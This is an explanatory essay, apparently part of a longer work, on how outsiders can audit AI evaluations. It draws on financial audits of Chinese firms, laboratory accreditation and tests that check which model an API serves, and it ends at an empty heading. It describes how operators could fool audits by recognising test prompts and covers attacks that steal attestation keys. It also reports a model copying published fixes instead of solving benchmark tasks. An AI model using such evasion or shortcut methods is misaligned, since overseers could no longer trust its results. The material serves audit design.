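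The PCAOB (2021) counted 191 public companies, together worth about $1.9 trillion, whose audit reports came from 15 mainland Chinese and Hong Kong firms in the 13 months to September 2021. Rappler (2023) reports that more than a decade of negotiations had failed to produce full access.

In 2020 Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act. If the PCAOB found for three consecutive years that foreign authorities were preventing full inspection of audit firms, companies that used those firms would be barred from trading on American markets. The PCAOB made the first such finding in December 2021. The penalty would have fallen on the listed companies, but the authorities that refused access had good reason to care what happened to some of their country's largest businesses.

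In April 2022, China withdrew its requirement for Chinese-led inspections, and its securities regulator began helping the PCAOB obtain documents. In August, the two sides signed an agreement that allowed the PCAOB to choose which firms and audits to inspect without consulting the Chinese authorities, to see complete working papers and keep what it needed, and to interview anyone involved in the audits. The PCAOB's chair said that the agreement granted full access "on paper" but that the PCAOB still had to find out whether it would work in practice.

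The PCAOB sent more than 30 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks, where they inspected eight audits by two firms, KPMG Huazhen in mainland China and PricewaterhouseCoopers in Hong Kong. The PCAOB deliberately included kinds of audit that the authorities had previously kept it from inspecting, such as those of large state-owned companies. The staff started with five audits and later added three, one of them because of something a firm disclosed on the first day. They also requested documents in two batches to see whether the authorities would meet both deadlines, and the authorities met them. The PCAOB reported that nobody had withheld or redacted anything it requested, and in December 2022 it withdrew its earlier finding.

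The first inspection reports, which the PCAOB published in May 2023, found serious deficiencies in all four audits at KPMG Huazhen and three of the four at PricewaterhouseCoopers. In each of these seven audits, the inspectors believed the firm had not obtained enough evidence to support its opinion. At KPMG the affected areas included revenue, according to Compliance Week's *PCAOB finds ‘unacceptable’ deficiency rates in first China/Hong Kong inspections*. The PCAOB called the deficiency rates unacceptable but said they were consistent with its first inspections elsewhere.

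Inspectors found inadequate work in seven of the eight audits, so a signed opinion from a well-known firm was poor evidence that the work behind it was adequate. For years, investors had no way of learning this because the files were closed. The seven companies' accounts were not necessarily false, since an audit can lack evidence for a figure that happens to be correct. Seven out of eight is also not a reliable estimate for all Chinese audits, because the inspectors chose files partly for their risk and complexity.

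Regulators' access to an audit firm also doesn't show that its audits are good. Vedder Price's *PCAOB Issues New HFCA Act Determination Report* points out that the favourable finding of December 2022 concerned the PCAOB's ability to inspect the firms, not the quality of their audits. When the PCAOB announced that it was withdrawing its unfavourable 2021 finding, it also reported numerous potential deficiencies.

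The PCAOB credits the 2020 law with opening the firms to inspection. The timing supports this, since the main concessions came within months of the first finding against China, after many years without agreement. The threat was also large, with roughly 200 companies at risk according to the SEC's *PCAOB Agreement with China on Audit Inspections and Investigations*. But the PCAOB has an interest in presenting the law as a success, and other aspects of US-China relations may have played a part. In late 2022 Congress shortened the three-year limit to two years, increasing the pressure to keep access open.

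The agreement has lasted, though American officials keep re-examining it. In July 2025 the PCAOB permanently barred a small Hong Kong firm and its only partner and fined them $75,000, partly over audit work for Luckin Coffee (Bloomberg Tax, *US Audit Board Chair Presses China Inspection Access on Last Day*, 2025). The head of the SEC, the US securities regulator, told senators in February 2026 that the board would evaluate whether access was "robust" (Bloomberg Tax, *Chinese Auditor Oversight Set for Renewed Scrutiny Under Atkins*, 2026). In October the PCAOB's chair, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in China and watched inspections in Shanghai (China Economic Review, *US top auditor visits China for inspections*, 2026).

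Logothetis also plans to have inspectors spend less time on individual audit files and more on each firm's system of quality control, Vien reports in *PCAOB approves modernized inspections*. This could reveal weaknesses that affect many audits at once, much as testing a network configuration covers every run that uses it. The risk is that a firm's system can look sound on paper while its audits are poor. Inspectors found the seven deficient audits by reading the files.

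METR's access at OpenAI in 2026 was much narrower than the access the PCAOB gained from the three rights in the China agreement, because OpenAI set the dates, supplied the data and could edit the report. The law also limits what the PCAOB can publish. Weaknesses in an audit firm's quality control stay confidential for a year while the firm tries to correct them, and the PCAOB publishes them only if it is not satisfied with the result.

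### How laboratories earn trust at a distance

Similarly, a factory that buys a chemical analysis from a testing laboratory, or a regulator that reads it, usually cannot watch the test or check the instruments. The common solution is accreditation, in which a specialist body examines the laboratory on their behalf. The main international standard for laboratory accreditation is ISO/IEC 17025.

Assessors who apply ISO/IEC 17025 look at a laboratory's staff, equipment, methods and records, and watch people carry out tests. They check that the laboratory has calibrated its instruments against recognised references and can estimate the uncertainty of its results. Accreditation applies to particular kinds of test, so a laboratory accredited to measure lead in water may not be accredited to measure pesticides in food. The standard also requires a laboratory to identify results that came from an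 outside provider, so a customer can see when a subcontractor did part of the work but cannot judge from this how well the subcontractor did it.

Accredited laboratories also compare their results with those of other laboratories, often through proficiency testing. An organiser sends the same material to many laboratories, which measure it without knowing the expected answer. The organiser then gives each one a score:

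z = (x − X) ÷ σ

Here x is the laboratory's result, X is the accepted value, and σ is the spread the organiser considers acceptable. Suppose a water sample contains 50 micrograms of lead per litre and σ is 4. A laboratory that reports 63 has a z-score of 3.25. By the usual convention, a score beyond 2 in either direction is a warning and a score of 3 or more is a failure.

Proficiency testing checks a laboratory's results directly, so it can expose a fault that nobody noticed in the laboratory's documents. But a laboratory usually knows which sample is the test and may handle it with unusual care. The accepted value can also be wrong. It has an independent basis if the organiser prepared the sample with a known amount of lead, but if it is just the average of the participants' results, an error common to all of them will go unnoticed, which is another common-cause failure. Finally, a laboratory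 that measures the test sample accurately can still invent results for its customers.

Accreditation would be of limited use in trade if every country insisted on examining foreign laboratories itself. Under a mutual recognition arrangement that the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation set up in 2000, accreditation bodies evaluate one another and accept results from one another's laboratories. A regulator in one country may then rely on a test done in another because the local accreditation body assessed the laboratory and foreign accreditation bodies assessed that body. These assessments reduce the need for repeated inspections, but the regulator is relying on others' judgement for each of them and for the test itself.

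### Data that regulators accepted from contract laboratories

Synapse Labs, a contract research company in Pune, India, tested generic medicines for their manufacturers. Its studies compared how much of the active substance reached the blood from the generic and from the original. Regulators use such studies to decide whether a generic can replace the original, and European authorities had approved hundreds of medicines that Synapse had tested this way. The rules for clinical studies cover this work, not ISO/IEC 17025, but regulators relied on Synapse much as people rely on laboratories that follow that standard.

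An inspection found irregularities in Synapse's study data and weaknesses in its documentation and computer systems. Spain's medicines agency asked for a Europe-wide review, which covered more than 400 medicines whose approval depended on Synapse's data. In December 2023 the European Medicines Agency (EMA) recommended suspending all but 35, for which it found adequate evidence from other sources. It re-examined the decision and confirmed it in March 2024. Manufacturers could have a suspension lifted by supplying new data, and national authorities could delay suspending medicines that patients critically needed.

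The agency acted because it no longer had good reason to believe that the medicines matched the originals, although it had no evidence that they were harmful or ineffective. This is similar to an auditor declining to give a clean opinion. In June 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also told manufacturers to repeat Synapse's studies elsewhere. The affected medicines kept their American approval, but the FDA no longer recommended that pharmacists automatically substitute them for the brand-name versions.

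Practices at one laboratory, Synapse, put the approvals of all these medicines in doubt, although the approvals may have looked independent because the medicines came from many companies. The 35 medicines with supporting evidence from outside Synapse were safer from this failure, even if nobody suspected a problem when that evidence was obtained.

In a February 2024 letter, the FDA warned medical device manufacturers that it was receiving more applications with unreliable data from outside laboratories, including many in China and India. Some of the data were fabricated or copied from applications for other devices. The FDA said it could not rely on such data to authorise a device, and it told manufacturers to check the laboratories they hired and verify the results themselves. The letter did not withdraw any existing approvals.

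A single manufacturer would have had difficulty noticing copied data because it could see only its own test results, but the FDA could compare applications from competing companies. An auditor or regulator with access to several AI developers' evaluation records could make similar comparisons and notice, for example, that two supposedly separate networks had the same machine addresses or the same unexplained outgoing connection.

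### What AI evaluation has and has not adopted

Some of these practices are already appearing in AI evaluation. Brundage and colleagues' assurance levels distinguish limited confidence from high confidence, as financial auditors do, and their proposed audit reports would list anything the auditor could not examine. Anthropic's new requirements for its testing partners and Irregular's promise to agree more clearly with customers on each test's set-up could help settle who is responsible for what. But these are the companies' own commitments, and neither appears to have published an independent type 2 report on whether the new controls work.

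Outside AI evaluators also work under less formal rules than financial auditors. An accountant follows a standard, ISA 402, that determines when a provider's letter is insufficient and when to refuse an opinion. METR's reviews at OpenAI and Anthropic depended on agreements with the companies, and METR decided for itself how to describe the evidence it did not have. It often did so carefully, but another evaluator could choose differently without breaking any comparable rule.

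Proficiency testing would be harder to copy for AI audits, because nobody knows the true capability of a new model. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol varied enormously with the scoring rule, so two evaluators could disagree widely even if both measured accurately. They would have to agree on the rule before anyone could judge their competence by comparing their results. The joint tests by government AI institutes are an early attempt at such comparisons.

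The test environment is easier to check than the score, because an organiser can plant a known fault in it. The organiser could give several evaluation partners the same simulated network, with a hidden route to the internet, and record which partners found the route before starting a run. A partner that missed it would fail however capable the model was. The organiser should vary the hidden routes, since a partner might learn to look for a particular fault. This exercise would test skill but not honesty, so the organiser would still need surprise checks during ordinary work.

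AI evaluation also lacks an established way to withdraw results when the test behind them turns out to be unsound. The EMA knew which medicines depended on Synapse's studies, so it could ask the manufacturers for other evidence and suspend the approvals that had none. No comparable public list shows which safety claims or release decisions depended on Irregular's faulty network. Even if Irregular published the exact settings and dates, an outside auditor would still have to ask each developer which decisions had used the affected results.

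## Testing the infrastructure from outside

The organiser of a proficiency test can learn about a laboratory without entering it. An auditor can study an evaluation set-up in a similar way, by sending something into it and examining what comes back. The auditor might submit a task with a known answer, repeat some of the runs elsewhere, or test whether the interface serves the claimed model.

### Tasks with a known answer

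A harness works the same way whether a model or a short program sends it commands. An auditor can test it by replacing the model with a program that carries out a known solution, and then with one that does nothing. If the program that does nothing earns points, the scorer is faulty. If the known solution gets less than full marks, something in the set-up, such as a missing tool or a crashed machine, is probably lowering the models' scores as well.

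Such programs can check other facts that an auditor usually takes on trust. One could check whether the harness still includes the opening instructions in the text it sends after 500 steps. Another could keep working until the harness stops it, which would reveal the real limit on time or tokens.

To test the boundary of a sandbox, the auditor can put a random string on a web server they control and set a task that requires fetching it. A model inside a closed network cannot solve this task, so a correct answer proves that a route to the internet is open. The server also records the request, giving the auditor a log that the sandbox operator cannot edit. Using a new string for each run rules out answers left over from earlier runs.

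Failure to return the string is much weaker evidence. A model that finds an open route 60% of the time would fail five times in a row only about 1% of the time (0.4⁵ ≈ 0.01), but one that finds it 10% of the time would do so about 59% of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). A program that methodically tries many kinds of traffic is more reliable than a model, which may refuse or give up, but the program tests only the machines it can reach in that run.

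If a partner reaches the model through the developer's API, the developer can run this check without entering the partner's premises, by having a program respond in place of the model in a few runs. The program should contact only the auditor's own server, so that the check does not become another intrusion.

An open boundary can also show up in ordinary scores. Cursor, a company that makes an AI coding tool, studied SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming problems from real software projects. It found that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the published fix, instead of working it out, in 63% of the model's successful solutions. When Cursor restricted internet access and sealed the projects' version histories, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Cursor made both changes together, so the figures do not isolate the effect of internet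 access. They suggest that a fall in score understates how often a model looks up answers. Retrieved fixes accounted for about 55 of Opus's 87 points, but it lost only 14 when it had to solve the problems itself.

Known-answer tasks can mislead an auditor if the answer key is wrong. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. An auditor who used those tasks without checking them might blame a sound set-up for failures that the tasks caused. Even sound tasks may not run on every set-up. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in the related SWE-bench Verified when it tested its o3 and o4-mini models, because of infrastructure difficulties. The auditor should therefore first confirm that each known solution passes on a machine they control.

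### Repeating runs on the auditor's own machines

To repeat an evaluation, the auditor needs the tasks, the harness, the settings and access to the model. The auditor runs a sample of the tasks on their own machines and compares the results with the original ones. If they match, that is good evidence that the published score did not depend on some peculiarity of the original machines, though a fault in a shared harness will affect both sets of results. A mismatch is harder to interpret, because legitimate differences in infrastructure also change scores.

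Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) began when the company's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests models on command-line tasks, did not match the official leaderboard. As many as 6% of the company's runs were also crashing. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system stopped any task that exceeded this amount even briefly, while the leaderboard's system allowed short peaks. The two systems were therefore giving different tests, and neither score was false.

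Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six resource limits, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts to no limit, with the same model, harness and tasks. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% of tasks under the strict limit to 2.1% at three times the recommended amount and 0.5% with no limit. Up to three times the recommended amount, the success rate did not change significantly (p = 0.40), because most of the tasks that crashed would have failed anyway. Above that point, success rose by almost four percentage points while errors fell by only 1.6 points, because the model was solving tasks in ways that the tighter limits had ruled out, such as installing large software packages. Success was six points higher with no limit than under the strict one (p < 0.01).

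The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, a set of coding problems that need less memory. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each and found that five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. It also noticed that scores seemed to vary with the time of day, perhaps because its API was slower when busy, but did not measure the variation. An outside evaluator is more exposed to such effects than a developer, which can reserve machines for its own tests.

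Anthropic advises readers to doubt leaderboard differences of less than three points unless the configurations are documented and match. This is sensible, though the largest gap it measured was twice that size. It found the same direction of effect in several of its own models but did not rigorously test other companies' models.

Scores also vary when nobody changes the infrastructure. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, using three models and two harnesses. The score from a single pass through the problems varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the pass. The standard deviation was more than 1.5 points even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness from a model's choice of words.

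### What a failed repetition proves

Suppose a developer reports 70% on a coding benchmark and an auditor gets 66%. If each score comes from one pass with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points (1.5 × √2). With no real difference, the two scores would fall within about 4.2 points of each other 95% of the time, so chance could explain the 4-point gap.

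Averaging ten passes on each side would reduce this margin to about 1.3 points. The four-point gap would then be real, but it could still come from an honest difference in memory limits, since Anthropic saw a six-point gap when only those limits differed. More runs reduce only the randomness, so accounting for different machines requires matching their configurations or measuring how much the configurations affect the score.

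Small samples also limit what outside testing can show. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts at AISI's simulated network. If an auditor repeated the ten attempts and got no successes, the difference could easily be due to chance (Fisher's exact test gives p ≈ 0.21).

When a repetition fails, the auditor can learn more by comparing individual tasks than by comparing totals. If the missing points come from tasks that ran out of memory in only one of the two runs, the resource limit is probably the cause. If they come from tasks whose answers are available online, the auditor should ask about the network boundary.

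If an auditor gets a higher score than the developer on a test for a dangerous capability, and the model did not cheat, the auditor has shown that the capability exists. This holds whether the developer's lower score was due to poor machines, bad luck or concealment. A lower score from the auditor proves much less, because the auditor's own set-up may have held the model back.

To judge whether a gap between results is unusual, auditors need to know how much competent evaluators' results normally differ. Joint tests by government AI institutes could help establish this. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes a pilot led by the American, British and Singaporean institutes before the network's first meeting, in San Francisco in November 2024. The network's next exercise tested how well models follow safety rules in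 different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

A third exercise, published in July 2025, covered AI agents and the risks of leaked information, fraud and cyberattack. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes the exercise's purpose as aligning the participants' approaches. According to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025), three members, including the European Union's AI Office, ran the cyber evaluations.

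Anthropic changed one setting at a time in its experiment, so it could tell what caused the gap. In a joint exercise, institutes run the same tasks but may differ in their machines, settings and staff all at once. These exercises can show how much honest evaluators' results differ, which an auditor needs to know when judging a failed repetition, but the causes of the differences are hard to identify.

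### Whether the interface serves the claimed model

An auditor who tests a model through an API also needs to know which model is producing the responses. Most research on this problem concerns companies that resell access to other developers' models and could save money by substituting a cheaper one. Asking the model to identify itself does not help much. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that models often gave their family name correctly but gave reliable answers about their size or numerical precision less than 5% of the time. A hidden instruction could usually make them identify as a different model.

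Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare the interface's answers with answers from a trusted copy of the model. They send 25 prompts ten times each and count how often two answers to the same prompt have the same token in the same position. They then calculate the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of the distance between the two sets of answers:

MMD = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 × E[k(x, y)]

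Here x and x′ are answers from the trusted copy, y and y′ are answers from the interface, k is the number of positions where two answers match, and E means the average. Suppose two answers from the same source match in 12 positions on average, but answers from different sources match in 10. The MMD is then 12 + 12 − 2 × 10 = 4. It would be close to zero if the models were identical. To decide whether 4 is too large to be chance, the researchers compare the trusted copy with itself 1,000 times and count how often the result is at least 4.

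They applied the test to 31 commercial interfaces to Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, at a cost of less than $1 per audit. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of the published models. The differences could come from compressing the model, adding a watermark to its text or making a mistake in its settings, so the result does not show that 11 companies cheated.

The test is weaker against subtle changes. When Cai and colleagues tried it on smaller models compressed by storing their numbers at lower precision, it detected fewer than 20% of the substitutions. Text classifiers trained to tell compressed models from the originals did no better than guessing.

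Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, need only one answer per prompt from the interface. They generate many answers to the same prompt with their own copy of the model, score each by how predictable its words are to that copy, and find where the interface's answer ranks among them. If the models are the same, the ranks, expressed as fractions between 0 and 1, should spread evenly. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how far they depart from an even spread:

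ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ[(2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎]²

Here n is the number of prompts and r₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest rank. A cheaper model tends to produce answers that are unlikely under a related, more expensive model, so too many ranks fall near one end and ω² grows.

Both tests assume that the auditor knows how an honest company would run the model. But honest companies choose different temperatures, add their own instructions or discourage repetition, often without saying so. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) recalibrated adapted versions of both tests to tolerate these differences. With 200 requests and short answers, neither recalibrated test detected a company that sent 10% of requests to a different model.

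Their own method, API-TAIL, uses the fact that an honest setting shifts all the answers together, while occasional substitution produces a few very odd ones. For each answer, it calculates

z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) ÷ √(Σσₜ²)

where sₜ is how surprising the token at position t is to the genuine model, Hₜ is how surprising a token there would be on average, and σₜ² is the variance. It then picks the single temperature that brings the average z closest to zero, which removes most of the effect of honest settings, and counts the answers that still have a z above 3. In the main trials, more than five to eight such answers out of 200, depending on the model and the type of request, counted as evidence of substitution.

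In simulated audits, API-TAIL falsely flagged each of the 26 ordinary honest interfaces at most 6.9% of the time. But when the researchers left repetition penalties out of the calibration, the false-alarm rate for one model developer's own interface rose to 26.9%. Another interface openly added its own instructions to every request, and API-TAIL flagged it in 79% to 99% of audits. An auditor who treated every alarm as fraud would therefore sometimes accuse a company that was serving the right model.

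Zhu's test and API-TAIL both need a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that define it, which an auditor rarely has for a leading commercial model. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, need only a trusted interface. They ask a model to make a simple choice, such as picking a number or a colour, because models have characteristic preferences. Five such questions, asked 50 times each, produce a fingerprint. A chi-squared test compares the suspect and trusted answers to each question, and the researchers combine the five p-values as follows:

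T = (1/5) × Σ tan[π(½ − pⱼ)]

Very small p-values dominate this sum. If one question gives a p-value of 0.0001 and the other four give 0.5, the combined p-value is still about 0.0005.

| Test | Requests to the interface | What the auditor needs for comparison | Reported detection | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing (Gao and colleagues) | 250 | Answers from a trusted copy | Median of 77.4% of compressed or watermarked versions | Repeats each prompt, which an operator may notice |
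| Rank test (Zhu and colleagues) | One per prompt | The model's weights | Better than MMD for the same number of requests, in the researchers' trials | Honest settings can hide or imitate a substitution |
| API-TAIL (Mei and colleagues) | 200 | The model's weights | At least 69% in 13 of 16 settings, with 10% of requests substituted | At most 7% for one earlier release of the same model giving long answers |
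| Choice fingerprint (Miao and colleagues) | 250 | A trusted interface | Over 99.5% correct decisions for four models, when every request is substituted | Cannot distinguish a new model from new instructions or tools |

The percentages are not directly comparable, because the researchers tested different models and different kinds of substitution. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used Gao's test on three resellers, warns that passing does not certify that a company is serving the right model, because the test covers only the sampled answers.

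The main difficulty in auditing a developer this way is finding a trusted reference to compare the model against. An auditor can check a reseller's answers against the developer's own API, but that API is not an independent reference when the developer is under suspicion. An unreleased model may have no other interface. The auditor can still fingerprint the same interface during the evaluation and again after release. A difference between the fingerprints could reveal that the developer released a different checkpoint from the one tested, although added safeguards or instructions could also cause it.

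### When more queries do not help

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, published on 25 November 2026, Goyal, Cen and Ho tried to measure how far more queries or more computing power can make up for an auditor's limited access. They trained small neural networks to act as the auditor and varied how much of the model the auditor could see, how many queries it could make and how large the auditor's network was. Access ranged from the final answer alone to the model's hidden layers, the intermediate stages of its calculation. They repeated each combination 64 times.

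One of Goyal and colleagues' three tasks closely resembles the problem of a dishonest operator. A developer receives a query but returns the model's real answer to a different query, chosen so that the answer reverses the result and looks equally confident. The auditor has to identify these false answers. Goyal and colleagues measured success by AUROC, the chance that the auditor rates a randomly chosen false answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, so random guessing scores 0.50.

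When the auditor saw only the model's final answers, it scored about 0.50 regardless of how many queries it made or how large its network was. Access to the model's raw score added 0.08 on average, access to the hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06, and access to the layer nearest the input added another 0.05. With this access, making more queries helped, but only up to about 100 per model.

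The other tasks gave different results. When the auditor estimated how differently a model treated two groups of people, more queries and a larger network helped more than access, because the answers already contained the necessary information. When it tried to detect lies by four large language models, it scored 0.92 with 100 transcripts and access to one hidden layer, 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no such access, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one layer. Even with the most data and full access, its score fell from an average of 0.99 on familiar kinds of lie to 0.67 on kinds it had not trained on.

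The result on false answers comes from 1,500 very small models with five input numbers each, so the exact figures may not carry over to large language models, but the reason for the failure is more general. A plausible yes or no doesn't show which query produced it, and the auditor had no trusted copy to compare it with. The substitution tests succeed with text alone because they have such a reference. An auditor of an evaluation set-up should ask whether a reference exists before spending money on more queries.

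### Operators that recognise the test

An operator could defeat any of these methods by recognising the test and behaving well until it is over. Cai and colleagues describe how a company could do this by comparing incoming prompts with known benchmarks, then sending matches to the genuine model and all other prompts to a cheaper one. An evaluation partner could likewise close its network for a scheduled check and reopen it afterwards.

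Operators can recognise some tests more easily than others. A customer who asks for a random colour 50 times is conspicuous, and Miao and colleagues accept that an operator might route such questions to the genuine model. Their method of combining p-values helps only if the operator misses at least one useful question. Zhu's test and API-TAIL can use ordinary-looking prompts and ask each only once, which gives the operator much less to notice.

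The auditor can also run tests unannounced and mix them with ordinary runs. These tests can work even if the operator recognises most of them. Suppose an operator substitutes a cheaper model on all ordinary requests but recognises 90% of an auditor's 200 test requests and answers those honestly. The cheaper model still answers the other 20, so the substitution rate in the audit is 10%. At that rate, API-TAIL's median detection rate across the 16 settings was 99%. If the operator recognises 95% of the test requests, the substitution rate in the audit falls to 5% and the median detection rate to about 55%. The auditor can then make more requests or repeat the audit, although repeating it gives the operator more chances to learn what the tests look like.

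Unannounced tests are harder to arrange for a simulated network than for an API. Anyone can send an API a question, but an evaluation partner usually writes the tasks and knows which runs it has scheduled. A developer can still test the network without warning by secretly substituting a program for the model in some runs, since the partner sees only the commands and assumes the model sent them. The partner may notice when it reads the transcript, but by then the program has recorded whether the network was open.

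The objection also matters much less for honest mistakes. Irregular did not know its connection was open, so it had no reason to close it before an inspection, and even an announced test could have found it.

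## Cryptographic and hardware proof of what was run

An outside test shows how a set-up behaves while the auditor is testing it, but the published score comes from other runs. To learn about those runs without relying on the machines' operator, the auditor needs evidence from each run that the operator could not have faked. Cryptography and specialised chips can provide such evidence for some facts, such as which model answered, but it is much harder to get for the network around the model.

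### Committing to a test in advance

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody has found two different files with the same hash under SHA-256, a widely used hash function. An operator can therefore publish a file's hash, called a commitment, before a run and give the auditor the file afterwards. The auditor hashes the file, and if the result matches the commitment, nobody has changed the file since the operator published the hash.

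Suppose a configuration file contains only the word "false" if the test network is closed, or "true" if it can reach the internet. The SHA-256 hash of "false" begins with fcbcf165, and that of "true" begins with b5bea41b. The operator publishes the hash of "false" on Monday and runs the test on Tuesday. If the operator gives the auditor a file that reads "true" on Friday, the auditor can hash it and see that the result, which begins with b5bea41b, doesn't match the published hash.

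This commitment does not keep the setting secret, because anyone can hash both words and see which one matches. The operator can prevent this by hashing the file together with a long random string, called a salt, and revealing the salt later. A commitment to a whole evaluation might look like this:

C = H(salt ‖ H(model) ‖ H(test set) ‖ H(configuration))

Here H is the hash function and ‖ means concatenation. The operator can later reveal the salt, the configuration and the hashes of the other two files. The auditor can then check the configuration against C without seeing the model or the test questions.

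A commitment stops an operator from changing the test set or the token limit after seeing the score, but the operator could still make ten commitments and reveal only the most convenient one. The auditor should therefore receive every commitment when the operator makes it. If the configuration also states how many runs the operator plans, the auditor can tell if any are missing.

A commitment covers the file but not the machines that are supposed to follow it. In the 2026 incidents, the isolation guards were not set up as Irregular intended. Irregular could have committed to "false" in good faith, and the auditor's check would have succeeded while the connection was open. The commitment would still have left a dated record of what Irregular meant to build, which would help settle whether the cause was a misconfiguration or a misunderstanding with its customers.

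The hash of the model is even harder to use. An auditor without the model's weights cannot hash them. Even an auditor with the weights could not tell from the hash whether that model produced the answers. Linking the committed model to the answers takes either hardware the auditor trusts or a mathematical proof.

### What a chip can attest

Remote attestation is a signed statement from a chip about which software it has loaded. It usually accompanies a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the processor that encrypts its memory so that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter what runs there. The details differ between manufacturers, but the process generally works like this:

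1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip and issues certificates that link the chip's signatures to the manufacturer.
2. As software loads, the chip hashes each program and adds the hash to a running value called the measurement. The new measurement is H(old measurement ‖ H(program)), so changing any program, or the order of loading, changes the final value.
3. The auditor sends the machine a random number, so that the operator cannot reuse an old report.
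4. The chip signs a report that contains the measurement and the random number. The report also has a short field that the software can fill in, for example with a hash of the test results.
5. The auditor checks the signature, the certificates and the random number, then compares the measurement with the value that the approved software should produce.

The final comparison takes the most work. A matching measurement shows that the machine loaded a particular harness, but someone still has to read the harness's code to check whether it drops earlier steps or credits copied answers. The auditor also has to build the software from its source code and get a file identical to the operator's, since even a trivial difference changes the hash.

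Attestation is well suited to confirming which checkpoint ran. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report on a workshop about verifying AI systems, proving which version of a model is running appears feasible with current methods and would be commercially useful. Such proof would let an auditor check whether a company is still running the model that outsiders evaluated. Developers also have their own reasons to adopt the hardware, such as protecting model weights and users' data, and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents tools for doing so.

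*Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running safety benchmarks inside trusted execution environments, so that auditors and users can verify that a model complies with a standard without exposing sensitive data or the model. In such a design, the developer and the auditor each check the attestation before the developer sends encrypted weights and the auditor sends encrypted questions. Only the approved software can decrypt them. It runs the test and releases the score with a signed report. Because neither side sees the other's secrets, this removes one of the main reasons for refusing an inspection. *Attestable Audits* acknowledges that both sides still depend on the hardware's manufacturer.

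Attesting the machine that ran the model would not have revealed the open connection in Irregular's tests. A measurement covers the software on one machine, and the fault was in the network. An auditor could ask for a report from the gateway, the machine through which traffic leaves the test network, that includes the firewall rules in its measurement. If someone had entered the wrong rules, the measurement would not have matched the one calculated from Irregular's design. But the measurement would still have matched if the traffic had left by another route, or if Irregular's own design had allowed internet access.

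A more useful approach is to have the chip attest to a connection test. The measured software can include a program that tries to reach outside addresses at the start of the run and every few minutes afterwards, then adds the results to the signed report. Without visiting the site, the auditor would know that the test ran and what the results were. This would probably have exposed the 2026 fault, but a dishonest operator could block the program's traffic and give the model a route through another machine.

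### Attacks by someone with access to the machine

In 2025, researchers published three attacks that use an interposer, a device placed between the processor and its memory, against trusted execution environments. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed one of these attacks, Battering RAM, using a device that KU Leuven says costs less than 50 euros. The device behaves normally while the machine starts, so the machine passes its security checks. The attacker then switches the device on, and it redirects protected memory addresses, letting the attacker corrupt encrypted data or replace it with older data, according to The Hacker News (2025). An auditor who received a valid attestation at the start of a ten-hour run would therefore not know whether someone had tampered with the memory in the fifth hour.

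Battering RAM affects Intel and AMD systems that use DDR4, an older type of memory. WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, also attacks DDR4 machines, but its interposer only reads the memory traffic. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) explains that the WireTap researchers used the interposer to build a dictionary that translates encrypted memory back into the original data. This works when the data can take only a few likely values.

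The same group then extended WireTap to newer DDR5 machines in an attack called TEE.fail. An attacker can use the captured data to extract cryptographic keys from Intel and AMD processors, including the keys that sign attestation reports. SecurityWeek reports that the stolen keys also undermine Nvidia's protection for graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most large AI models, and let an attacker run AI workloads without any protection. This is the most serious of the three attacks for an auditor, because an operator with the signing key could run any software, sign a report falsely stating that it ran the approved version, and pass every check on the auditor's list.

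AMD does not plan to fix the weakness, and says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that physical attacks are outside the scope of its protection. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) notes that the makers of these systems have always excluded physical attacks, but that the interposers for WireTap and Battering RAM cost only $50 to $1,000.

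Excluding physical attacks makes sense when the main danger is a remote hacker, but much less sense for an audit, because the party the auditor doubts often owns the machine and can open it in private. The exclusion is awkward even in cloud computing, since KU Leuven points out that the technology should protect customers' data from the cloud provider, which has the machines in its buildings.

Attestation gives an auditor much stronger evidence when the evaluation runs on machines the developer does not physically control. A developer that rents machines from a large cloud company would need help from the company or one of its employees to install an interposer, a device placed between the processor and memory. The auditor can also register particular machines in advance and reject reports from any others, which prevents an operator from using a key stolen from an unregistered machine. If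 the developer houses the machines itself, the auditor has to trust it not to tamper with the hardware.

None of this makes attestation less useful against honest mistakes, such as loading the wrong checkpoint, because an engineer who makes one will not have installed an interposer to hide it. But if several developers use the same kind of chip, their attestations are not independent evidence against deception, because one extracted key or design flaw could defeat them all.

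### Proving that a model produced an answer

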